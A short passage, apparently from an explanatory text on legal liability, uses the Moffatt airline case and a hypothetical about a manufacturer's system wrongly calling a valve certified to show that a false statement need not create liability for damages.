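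A company can also make a false assertion without being liable for it. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless, that he reasonably relied on what it told him, and that he lost money as a result. Suppose the manufacturer tested its system thoroughly, but the system told a customer that an uncertified valve was certified, and she bought a different valve because she preferred its colour. She would have no claim for damages of this kind, but the manufacturer would still have told her something false, and she could ask it to take the statement back.
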